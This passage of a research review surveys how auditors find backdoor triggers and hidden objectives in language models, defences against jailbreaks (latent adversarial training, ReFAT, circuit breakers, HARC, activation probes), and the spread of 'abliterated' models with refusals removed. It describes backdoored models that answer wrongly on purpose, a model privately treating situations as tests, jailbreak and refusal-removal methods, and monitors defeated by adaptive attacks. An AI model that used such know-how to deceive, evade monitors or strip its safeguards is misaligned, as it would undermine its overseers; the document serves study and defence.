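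The search worked much better with an internal target. The researchers trained a probe on examples of the audit trigger, then searched for text that activated the probe's direction. The resulting text made the model give deliberately wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. The search can therefore find a complicated trigger if it has the right target, but building the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have.

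Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to get such a target without examples when the trigger has a meaning. They assumed the auditor knew the bad behaviour but not what set it off. They learned steering vectors that made the model misbehave on prompts without the trigger, then compared the vectors with SAE features to work out what the trigger meant. The method identified the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

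### What a trigger does inside the model

Studying known triggers can help auditors decide where to look for unknown ones. Gaperon is a family of French-English models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One short Latin phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find the ten attention heads that mattered most for each trigger, comparing the real phrase with made-up Latin phrases of the same length. They made a similar list for ordinary text in the target language. Between three and six of the ten heads were on both lists, depending on the model and language, while random lists would rarely share even one. The trigger therefore seems to work largely through components that the model already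 used to control its output language. Lasnier and colleagues warn that a defence that looks for abnormal activations could miss this kind of backdoor.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. In the early layers, many attention heads gather information from the phrase into the last position. In the final layer, the MLP turns this information into a preference for French words, and accounts for about 63% of the total effect. For much of the middle of the network, probes trained to recognize French classify the triggered text as English, but disrupting the last position in any of these layers prevents the switch. The model must therefore carry the signal through these layers in a different form before reusing its language components at the end.

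The trigger also works when its three words are reordered. Five of the six possible orders caused the switch at least 96% of the time, and the exact reverse order did so 70% of the time. A search therefore has more than one correct answer, though scrambling the tokens within the words usually destroyed the effect.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on two of these models and found features that detected triggered prompts almost perfectly. But removing features of the attention and MLP outputs rarely stopped the language switch, and adding them rarely caused it. Features of the residual stream were more effective. In the best results for French, removing a group of them reduced the rate of switching by 79 percentage points, and adding a single feature made the model continue in French on 95% of prompts without the trigger.

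An auditor searching for the trigger should probably look for a feature that recognizes it, while a developer who wants to remove the behaviour needs a feature that controls the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues could tell these features apart because they already had the trigger. The SAE with the best removal result was also trained on data in which about 1% of examples contained the trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't build such a dataset.

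### Finding triggers without guessing tokens

A model may have memorized some of the examples used to plant a backdoor in it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a scanner they built for Microsoft that exploits this memorization. The scanner gets the model to reproduce training data, looks for strings that recur, and ranks them by whether they cause the unusual output probabilities and attention patterns that backdoor triggers tend to produce. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour in advance.

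The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that on a harder test with six models trained to write insecure code when triggered, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. This is a far better result than EPO's on passwords, although the models and triggers differed. The scanner works mainly for fixed triggers, and only if the model has memorized enough of the planted examples.

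Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorization in a backdoored model they had trained. Their own method compares the suspect model with a public model that the auditor assumes is clean. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. For any new prompt x, the anomaly score is

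s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(r_l(x), h_l(x))],

where h_l(x) is the suspect's activation in layer l at the end of the prompt, r_l(x) is the retrained model's, and cos is the cosine similarity between them. A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way the other model didn't learn.

Researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. One suspect model had a backdoor triggered when users express an obsession with a particular fantasy series. Prompts that merely mentioned the series scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Neither kind of prompt met the backdoor's condition, and the method doesn't require the model to generate answers. An auditor could therefore get two good clues about the trigger without activating the backdoor.

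Across eight backdoored models, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. Random rankings scored between 0.17 and 0.31. But Haselhorst and colleagues had included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. Prompts near a trigger also don't always stand out. For two of the four backdoors that the researchers planted themselves, prompts that nearly met the trigger condition scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts. And if the trigger is an arbitrary string, there may be no related prompts to find.

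### Looking inside or asking questions

An auditor could also just talk to the model. As with jailbreaks, each further attempt raises the chance of success. If 1% of varied prompts reveal the hidden behaviour, 300 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If only one prompt in a billion reveals it, no realistic number of prompts would be likely to find it.

Anthropic ran a blind exercise, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. One team secretly trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew the ratings were flawed. Three of four other teams discovered this objective. The investigations used training data, questioning and SAEs, so we can't tell from the overall result how much the SAEs contributed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, trentbrick and colleagues, 2025) describes later work in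 which AI agents carried out such audits and also uncovered a model's hidden goal.

*AuditBench* (2026) compares the tools more systematically. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an investigator agent that tries to identify these behaviours with 13 sets of tools. The most effective tools had another language model write many different prompts for the model being audited. Tools that examine or change the model's internal states could help, but mostly with models that were easier to audit.

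The internal tools may still have given good evidence. Anthropic found that tools which produced accurate evidence in separate tests often failed to improve the agent's results. The agent may have used them too little, failed to separate the useful evidence from the noise, or drawn the wrong conclusion. A human expert might do better. Even so, a developer auditing a model today has good reason to start by asking it a wide range of questions, and to turn to internal tools for behaviours that questions are unlikely to reveal.

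### Is planted behaviour a fair substitute?

Planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find, which is a possible weakness of all these tests. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planting a trojan tends to create a particularly strong link between trigger and response. In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, the behaviours that researchers planted by fine-tuning were concentrated in the main direction of the change to the model's weights, so keeping only that direction helped to isolate them. Behaviour that develops gradually during a long training run may not leave such a clear trace. The Gaperon triggers avoid this particular problem because their developers planted them during pretraining.

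Haselhorst and colleagues looked for behaviour that no researcher had planted, using censorship of sensitive political topics in two released Chinese models. Their rankings scored 0.30 and 0.22, compared with 0.16 for random rankings. These scores are much lower than those for any of the backdoored models, though the method can't establish whether anyone installed the censorship deliberately.

Planted behaviour can also be unusually hard to find, because whoever plants it can choose a meaningless string as the trigger and train the model to ignore similar strings. Ordinary training gives a model little reason to react to a random password, so behaviour that arises by itself is more likely to depend on a meaningful situation, such as signs that the model is being tested. Many different prompts could reveal such behaviour. But EPO's failure on the audit trigger suggests that a meaningful trigger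 isn't always easy to find.

If a tool fails to find a long password, that is therefore weak evidence about how well it would find natural behaviour. It is more worrying if the tool misses a strong link between a meaningful trigger and an obvious response, because natural links may be weaker and so harder to find.

There is direct evidence that attack-style search can find faults in image classifiers that nobody planted. Earlier researchers had discovered nine cases in which pasting one ordinary picture into another made an ImageNet classifier choose a particular wrong label. Without human help, SNAFUE found pictures that caused all nine errors, and in most cases they resembled the ones people had found. It also found new faults, such as the classifier mistaking envelopes for cartons when pictures of cats were pasted in.

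## Have these findings produced defences that hold?

Several training methods now use what researchers have learned about refusal, and they stop most of the attacks their designers tried. There is much less evidence about how well they stop adaptive attackers, who know how a defence works and design attacks to get past it.

### Attacking activations during training

The standard defence against attacks is adversarial training. Studies of language models often compare their results with those of R2D2, which runs GCG during fine-tuning and trains the model to refuse the prompts GCG finds. This is extremely slow, because GCG has to run a long search over tokens to find each prompt.

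Activations are easier to attack than text because they are continuous, which lets a search follow the gradient. Users of a chat product can't change the model's activations, but the developer can. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which Casper included in his fourth link, trains a model to refuse while the training program pushes the model's activations towards a harmful answer.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, started from evidence that fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful capabilities without removing them. They hoped that attacks on the hidden layers, where a model represents its input more abstractly, would lead to deeper changes. For a harmful request x with a safe answer y and a harmful answer ỹ, their method works roughly as follows:

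1. Run the model on x and take the activations f(x) from the residual stream. Sheshadri and colleagues used four layers spread through the network.
2. Keep the weights fixed and search for the change δ, no longer than a limit ε, that most favours ỹ over y. This is the inner search.
3. Keep δ fixed and update the weights so that the model prefers y again. This is the outer update.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model stays useful.

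In simplified form, the objective is

min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} [L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)],

where g is the rest of the model, θ stands for all the weights, and L is the loss for an answer, which is low when the answer is probable.

The two-number example used for steering shows both steps. Suppose a model refuses whenever r·a is above 3, where a is the activation and r = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful activation, (4, 5), scores 6.4, so the model refuses. If ε is 4, the best attack shifts this activation 4 units directly against r, to (1.6, 1.8), which scores 2.4, so the model complies. The outer update might then lower the threshold to 2, which restores the refusal. It can't lower the threshold much further, because the average harmless activation, (1, 1), scores 1.4, and a threshold below that would make the model refuse ordinary requests.

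Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3 8B:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model keeps rewriting the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
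| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The training in the last column also included attacks on the input embeddings, so LAT may not account for the whole improvement. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

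The same paper applied LAT to backdoors. Adding LAT to training that didn't use the trigger made it more effective at removing backdoors. This is useful because triggers are hard to find by search.

GCG, AutoPrompt and PAIR all adjust their prompts to the model they are attacking, so this was a harder test than a fixed list of jailbreaks. But none of them uses knowledge of LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues managed to jailbreak their Llama 3 model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

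### Replacing the search with the refusal direction

The inner search wasn't really necessary in the two-number example, because if one direction determines whether the model refuses, the best attack is to move against that direction. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence based on this idea, called ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction from the activations during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway.

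They first checked whether real jailbreaks act like this removal. They ran four attacks (GCG, PAIR, a genetic algorithm called AutoDAN, and a set of hand-written prompts) on 400 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and measured how each successful attack shifted the average activation. All four moved activations against the refusal direction far more than chance would predict. When the researchers reset the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working, with no visible loss in text quality.

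Yu and colleagues conclude that the attacks share a universal mechanism. The reset is weaker evidence for this than it seems, for the same reason that applies to the transfer of Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors.

They also tested whether the refusal direction approximates the worst possible attack on the activations by comparing it with 99 random directions of the same length. The refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging. But random directions are a weak standard for a worst case, and the direction found by LAT's inner search would have been a better comparison.

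ReFAT needs only a small change to ordinary fine-tuning. For a harmful request x with refusal y, and a harmless request x′ with helpful answer y′, it minimizes the average of

−p · log P(y | x, direction removed) − (1 − p) · log P(y | x) − log P(y′ | x′),

where p is the probability of removing the direction at a given step. The direction shifts as the weights change, so the program recalculates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

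Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with several alternatives. One was continuous adversarial training (CAT), which searches for harmful changes to the input embeddings. Averaging their results over the four text attacks gives these success rates:

| Training method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Forward and backward passes, relative to refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 71% | 35% | 0 and 0 |
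| Refusal training | 17% | 42% | 26% | 1 and 1 |
| R2D2 | 12% | 27% | not tested | 2,566 and 6 |
| CAT | 9% | 27% | 12% | 11 and 11 |
| LAT | 9% | not tested | not tested | 11 and 11 |
| ReFAT | 8% | 18% | 9% | 1.5 and 1 |

The results behind the averages varied. On Llama 3, LAT was better than ReFAT against GCG (9% compared with 13%) but worse against PAIR (21% compared with 12%). ReFAT reduced general ability only slightly. Llama 3's MMLU score fell from 65.9% to 65.2%, and the model still answered about 97% of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

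Yu and colleagues say ReFAT takes about 1,700 times less compute than R2D2, but that ratio counts only forward passes. When backward passes are included, their table shows that ReFAT takes about 1,000 times less compute than R2D2 and nine times less than CAT and LAT.

They also removed the refusal direction from the trained models, an attack that requires access to the weights. The original Llama 3 then gave harmful answers to 53% of requests, the LAT version to 45%, and the ReFAT version to 10%. The ReFAT model often still opened in a friendly tone but then declined, so its training had affected more than the first few words. However, it was trained against this exact attack.

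Yu and colleagues did not test ReFAT against attacks that look for other refusal directions. This matters because Wollschläger and colleagues found that models have several, so ReFAT might move refusal onto the others without making it harder to disable. GCG still got past the defence, often with prompts that put the model into a language or style unlike the instructions used to calculate the direction. Yu and colleagues suggest using more varied instructions, which would help only with variations that the developer anticipates.

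### Circuit breakers

ReFAT and LAT train a model to give a safe answer despite an internal attack. Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, aim to make the model unable to produce the harmful answer. Fine-tuning pushes the activations for harmful content towards a right angle with their original values, and keeps those for harmless content close to what they were. If a jailbreak gets the model to start a harmful answer, the altered activations should disrupt the rest.

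Results vary a lot between models. In *HARC*'s comparison, circuit breakers reduced the average success of four jailbreaks from 43% to 12% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 63% to 51% on Qwen 2.5 7B. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuit breakers reduced fluency almost to zero on three of four models. However, fluency was measured on answers to harmful requests, where broken text is roughly what the method is supposed to produce. A user who should get a clear refusal is worse off with broken text, but the result doesn't show that ordinary answers became unreadable.

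Neither comparison used an attack designed specifically to get past circuit breakers. *HARC* does cite work in which multi-turn attacks get past strong defences that alter a model's representations.

### Training recognition and refusal to go together

A model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it, as Zhao and colleagues found. The researchers behind *HARC* asked how particular jailbreaks exploit this gap. They measured the harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and the refusal direction at the chat-template token that follows, focusing on a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The three types of jailbreak had different effects:

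| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| The model plays an unrestricted character | Remains | Suppressed |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | Suppressed | Remains |
| The request is disguised as a programming task | Suppressed | Suppressed |

In the second row, the jailbreaks succeeded even though the refusal signal remained. So the refusal direction at this layer can't fully explain whether the model refuses.

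This result also seems to contradict Yu and colleagues' finding that PAIR moves activations against the refusal direction, but the two may be consistent. Yu and colleagues measured their direction at the last token of the user's turn and describe it as a predictor of harmfulness, so their "refusal feature" may be closer to what the other researchers call harmfulness.

HARC then looked at the model's activations while it wrote its answer. For the first two types of jailbreak, both signals came back strongly during the harmful answer, too late to prevent it. For the programming disguise, they came back only weakly.

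This led to a training method with two targets. Let p_h be the cosine similarity between an activation and the harmfulness direction, and p_r the similarity with the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the loss is

max(0, m − p_h) + max(0, m − p_r),

where m is the minimum similarity that training aims for. With m = 0.5, a jailbreak with p_h = 0.6 and p_r = 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal and leaves the harmfulness signal alone. For a harmless request, the loss penalizes any positive similarity with either direction. The method applies the same losses to the first 32 tokens of the answer, trains the model on written refusals, and penalizes changes to its answers to harmless requests.

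The researchers call this "coupling", although the formula treats the two signals separately and never rewards a connection between them. The two directions became more similar in the trained layers and later ones, so some connection seems to have developed anyway.

They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, using four jailbreaks:

| Model and training | Average attack success | Success of the programming disguise | Harmless requests refused |
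|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43% | 35% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 16% | 46% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 9% | 29% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 63% | 42% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 26% | 51% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HARC | 13% | 34% | 3% |

The reduction in unnecessary refusals is especially impressive because most defences increase them. Some of it may come from the penalty for changing harmless answers, which ordinary fine-tuning didn't have. The programming disguise remained the hardest attack to stop, as the analysis predicts, because it leaves little of either signal for training to strengthen. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the method reduced the disguise's success rate from 69% to 24%, and the rates of the other three jailbreaks to below 1%.

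PAIR adjusts its prompts to the model's replies, but the researchers did not test attackers who know about the defence. They say such tests are necessary before anyone makes strong claims about deployment. They also found that someone with the model's weights can undo the defence by fine-tuning, and that this is easier than undoing defences that change the model more broadly.

### Steering with sparse features

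Another approach steers the model while it runs, without changing its weights. An earlier attempt with SAE features, described above, reduced performance on safe inputs. Assogba and colleagues thought the problem was how researchers chose the features.

CC-Delta compares how a model processes a harmful request on its own and inside a jailbreak prompt. It looks only at the tokens of the request, which are identical in both, so any difference in feature activations must come from the surrounding text. If a feature averages 2.0 on the plain request and 0.5 inside the jailbreak, the jailbreak has reduced it by 1.5. CC-Delta selects the features that shift consistently over many pairs of prompts and adds the missing amount back when the model runs.

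The method uses an SAE to choose features but doesn't need one afterwards. An SAE's decoder adds up its features linearly, so the whole correction is one fixed vector that the developer adds to the residual stream. The fragility of SAE readings matters less here than it would for a monitor, because nothing reads the features while the model runs. However, the same vector also affects harmless requests, which probably explains some of the loss of usefulness.

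The researchers tested CC-Delta on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They chose the features using five jailbreak templates, then tested on those and seven others, including six that rewrite the request completely. CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better than contrastive activation addition on all four models, including against the unseen attacks. It usually needed tens or hundreds of features, which may be why earlier attempts with only a handful did badly. The main drawback was that the models became worse at following instructions, and this effect grew steadily as safety increased.

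LAT reached a higher maximum safety than CC-Delta on three of the four models. On the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, the two were about equally safe, and CC-Delta preserved more of the model's usefulness. LAT had about twice as much training data, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to CC-Delta. CC-Delta also has the practical advantage that developers can adjust its strength without retraining.

CC-Delta still outperformed contrastive activation addition against PAIR, which Assogba and colleagues call an adaptive attack. PAIR responds to the model's answers over up to 20 rounds, but it has no access to the steering vector or gradients. An attacker who knew the vector would be a much harder test.

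### Monitors in use

A developer can also monitor a model's activations for signs of misuse without changing the model. This is the most advanced practical use of interpretability methods. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that led Google DeepMind to deploy probes against cyberattack misuse in public versions of Gemini.

Probes are attractive mainly because they cost less to run. A monitor that uses a second language model to read every conversation may cost about as much as the model it monitors, whereas a probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed. The best probes in the study were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When Flash handled the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although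 the margins of error were wide.

Probes perform worse on inputs that differ from their training data. Those trained on short prompts didn't work reliably on long ones, and Kramár and colleagues had to change the design so that probes could still detect a harmful passage in a long document. Optimized attacks can also defeat monitors that read activations, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

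Newer probes follow a conversation as it develops. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one for Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion, and updates its score at every token. It can therefore flag a harmful request, lower its score if the model refuses, and raise it again if the model later starts to help. The team generated much of the training data through jailbreak search, using an automated attacker to produce realistic examples of misuse.

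The probe detected 93% of harmful passages, compared with 73% for a language model that read the text. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations. When misuse is rare, that still allows a lot of false alarms. If 10 out of 10,000 conversations were harmful, a monitor with these rates would catch about nine of them and could flag as many as 500 harmless ones. There should be fewer false alarms in practice, since most conversations are easier to judge than those in the test, but developers often add a second check to reduce them.

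Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had adapted to Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.3% to 0.6% when they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer. The attacks were adapted to the model, not the probe, so this result doesn't measure how well the probe would work against attackers trying to evade it.

Natural language autoencoders, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), are more open-ended than probes. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which encourages the first model to put useful information in the text. Training doesn't directly require the description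 to be true or readable, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods.

Anthropic used these descriptions in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They revealed cases in which the model represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its answer. This problem is different from jailbreaks, but a monitor reading only the model's output would miss it.

According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work within 18 months. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may catch less than they used to.

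### Did interpretability add anything?

Adversarial training doesn't require anyone to understand the model. R2D2 needs only an attack and a safe answer, and CAT needs only a gradient. LAT draws more on interpretability, because it relies on the idea that hidden layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does. But it doesn't identify any concepts, and on Llama 3 its average result was almost the same as CAT's.

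ReFAT, which depends on knowing the refusal direction, provides the best evidence that a specific finding helped. It did better than CAT on average on all three models, with about a ninth of the computation. The advantage was between one and nine percentage points, so the saving in computation matters more. Researchers could be more confident that the refusal direction is responsible if they repeated the training while removing a random direction instead. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from disturbing the activations, not from understanding refusal.

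The evidence from HARC is less direct, because the researchers compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and other safety methods but not with adversarial training. Their analysis did let them correctly identify which attack would be hardest to stop, which they couldn't have done from a list of success rates. Damping attention hijacking is another defence that came directly from studying a mechanism, although it targets only one kind of suffix.

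Interpretability has helped some defences need fewer resources and have fewer side effects. None of these studies shows that it makes a model resist an attacker who knows the defence and has time to work on it. A defence built on one known direction may even help such an attacker by revealing where to look.

The case for using interpretability is stronger in monitoring. Adversarial training can change a model's behaviour, but it can't reveal that the model represented a conversation as a test when its output doesn't mention this. Probes are also useful when developers don't understand the model in detail, because training a probe requires only labelled examples and access to the model's activations.

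## Do published findings help attackers more than defenders?

When researchers publish a way to find a model's refusal direction, developers learn what to protect, but anyone with the model's weights can use the same method to find the direction and remove it. Researchers call findings and tools like this "dual-use" because they serve both protective and harmful ends.

The harm from publishing a finding depends on what the finding is, who might misuse it, what access they have, and what they would have done otherwise. Knowing about the refusal direction gives little direct help to users of a closed chat product, because they can't remove it from the model's activations. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can remove it, but could also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Publishing this finding therefore adds harm only through people who have the weights, want a model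 that doesn't refuse, and would not otherwise have got one.

### The argument that publishing added no risk

In their 2024 post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues concluded that publishing their method, which jailbreaks a model by changing its weights, introduced no new risk. Earlier studies had already shown that fine-tuning on a set of malicious examples cheaply removes a chat model's safeguards, though the new method was simpler and cheaper still. For every chat model in the study, people could also download the base model, which has had no safety training. Arditi and colleagues hoped that further evidence of how brittle safety training is would lead to better methods and help people decide whether to release the weights of more powerful models.

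The argument about fine-tuning is stronger than the argument about base models, because someone who wants an assistant that reliably follows instructions would still have to train a base model to follow them.

The argument also assumes that anyone who really wanted a model without refusals would have fine-tuned one. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, believed this at the time. In a later review of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, he wrote that he had been wrong and "there was real demand". He thinks the technique became popular because it is easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because other people made good software and tutorials for it. He still believes that jailbroken open models would have been available without the paper, and that its influence on research matters more than its other effects.

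### How far modified models have spread

The popular version of the technique is called "abliteration", and many people put "abliterated" in the names of the models they modify. A comment on the post pointed to more than 2,000 such models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Nanda's review put the number at about 5,000, including three with over 100,000 downloads each. In May, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. The latest count, 8,159 in September, is from *IA sans censure (abliterated)* by Guézennec (2026), a French web consultant.

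The most detailed survey, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and also includes models that people modified by fine-tuning. It separates 3,471 original modified models from 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Each original has an average of 2.4 copies. Counts based on names probably include many copies too, so there are likely far fewer than 8,159 distinct abliterated models.

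People published about 89 original modified models a month in the 22 months before November 2025, when a tool that automates abliteration came into use. Over the next four and a half months, the rate rose to about 338 a month. In early 2026, the tool accounted for 54% of new originals. Arditi and colleagues' paper had been public for more than a year before this surge, so the tool seems to have affected the timing more than the paper did. The tool depends on the paper's finding, though. Researchers deciding whether to publish a method should ask how easily someone else could automate it, as well as whether it gives anyone a new ability.

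The number of modified models doesn't measure how many people gained access to one. Suppose 100 people want a particular model without refusals. Ten of them can fine-tune it, and abliteration enables another 30 to modify it themselves. This quadruples the number of people who can modify the model, but if just one of the first ten uploads the result, all 100 can download it, and abliteration makes no difference to who can get it. This was part of Nanda's original reasoning, and the demand for abliteration doesn't refute it.

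Abliteration makes a difference for models that would otherwise have been fine-tuned to remove refusals much later or not at all. 10a Labs found one user of the automated tool who had modified models from 72 families in 79 days. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports a search that found public versions with refusals removed for nine of ten base models. The finding behind abliteration has probably had its largest effect on how quickly modified versions of new open models appear and on how many models are modified.

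### Harm and benign use

Nobody has a good measure of the harm these models have caused, because people can run them on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask. Researchers have instead counted the applications that use the models.

10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. A language model classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest category, at 37%. No one manually checked a sample of these classifications, so the 25% figure is rough. It also reflects the applications' purposes, not whether anyone used them to cause harm.

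New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate before the automated tool appeared, at about the time a popular service made modified models easier to install. This suggests that the supply of modified models was not the main limit on their use, which weakens the case that producing them faster did much harm.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey, identified 11,598 uncensored models, 52 web applications and 229 GitHub applications that used them, and 32 related listings on three underground forums. According to the listings, people on these forums mostly use the models for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. The survey also counts models that never had safeguards, including the most downloaded model on the list, a base model from Mistral with over 19 million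 downloads. It therefore doesn't measure how much harm comes from removing refusals, though it does support the claim that people had other options.

Michigan Public reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack, and that a cybercrime forum user recommended the automated tool to someone planning scam calls. These cases are evidence of intent, but they don't show whether the models gave useful help or whether the people could have got it elsewhere.

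The evidence for benign use is no better. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the security company Alice, told reporters that models without safeguards can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, said that police might use them to simulate possible attacks. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) reports that a start-up makes money by removing refusals from models, which helps security teams but creates new risks of misuse. Much of this activity would fall into 10a Labs' "ambiguous" category, so not everything in that category is undetected crime.

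How much harm a modified model can do depends on what the original model could do. In 10a Labs' survey, 41% of the entries had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Larger open models are now much more capable. Transformer's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

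This increases the possible harm, but it doesn't change the comparison with fine-tuning, which could remove the same safeguards. It also makes small differences in speed more important. If a dangerous model appears without refusals a month earlier because the method is easy, defenders have a month less to prepare.

### How much does internal knowledge improve jailbreak search?

Knowledge of a model's internals could also help attackers find jailbreak prompts. This matters more for closed models, because a prompt found on an open model may transfer to a closed one.

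For a course project in 2024, Thomas Winninger tried to use the refusal direction to find jailbreaks. He adapted GCG to look for prompts that kept a model's activations away from the region associated with refusal, but found that this wasn't enough to produce a jailbreak. Cakar and colleagues later had a similar problem with suffixes that suppressed the refusal direction.

Winninger and others reported much better results in 2025 with a method called subspace rerouting. It had success rates of 80% to 95% on models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, and it took minutes or even seconds, while existing methods often failed or needed hours. This is the largest gain that researchers have attributed directly to knowledge of a model's refusal mechanism. Since a different way of using such knowledge worked, the earlier failure was weak evidence that it is useless to attackers.

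Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) report a more modest gain in *Refusal Before Decoding*. They used probes that predict refusal to guide an existing search method. The new version succeeded about as often as the original, but each iteration took up to 72% less time. At best, an attacker could run about three and a half times as many iterations in the same period. The total time saved also depends on how many iterations each version needs.

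The probes helped more on larger models. On the small models, the search often reached its limit whether or not it used a probe. Collu and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue to frontier systems. If it does, this kind of knowledge will help attackers most against the models that are hardest to jailbreak by other means.

Ben-Tov and colleagues' reward for attention hijacking is another direct gain, because it made suffixes more universal. An attacker who needs only one working prompt may not care about these improvements, because older methods or persistence may be enough. They matter more to someone who needs prompts for many requests or models. Developers who generate attacks for safety training also need many prompts, so a search that takes less compute helps them too.

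### Does understanding a safeguard make it easy to remove?

Some people conclude from the refusal direction that interpretability is bound to help attackers, because the mechanisms it explains best would be the easiest to disable. On this view, the property that makes refusal easy to understand also makes it easy to remove. A report from Alice (2026) describes refusal as a "concentrated, removable signal" rather than a deep property of a model. In its tests, one model that had refused every prompt complied with every prompt after abliteration.

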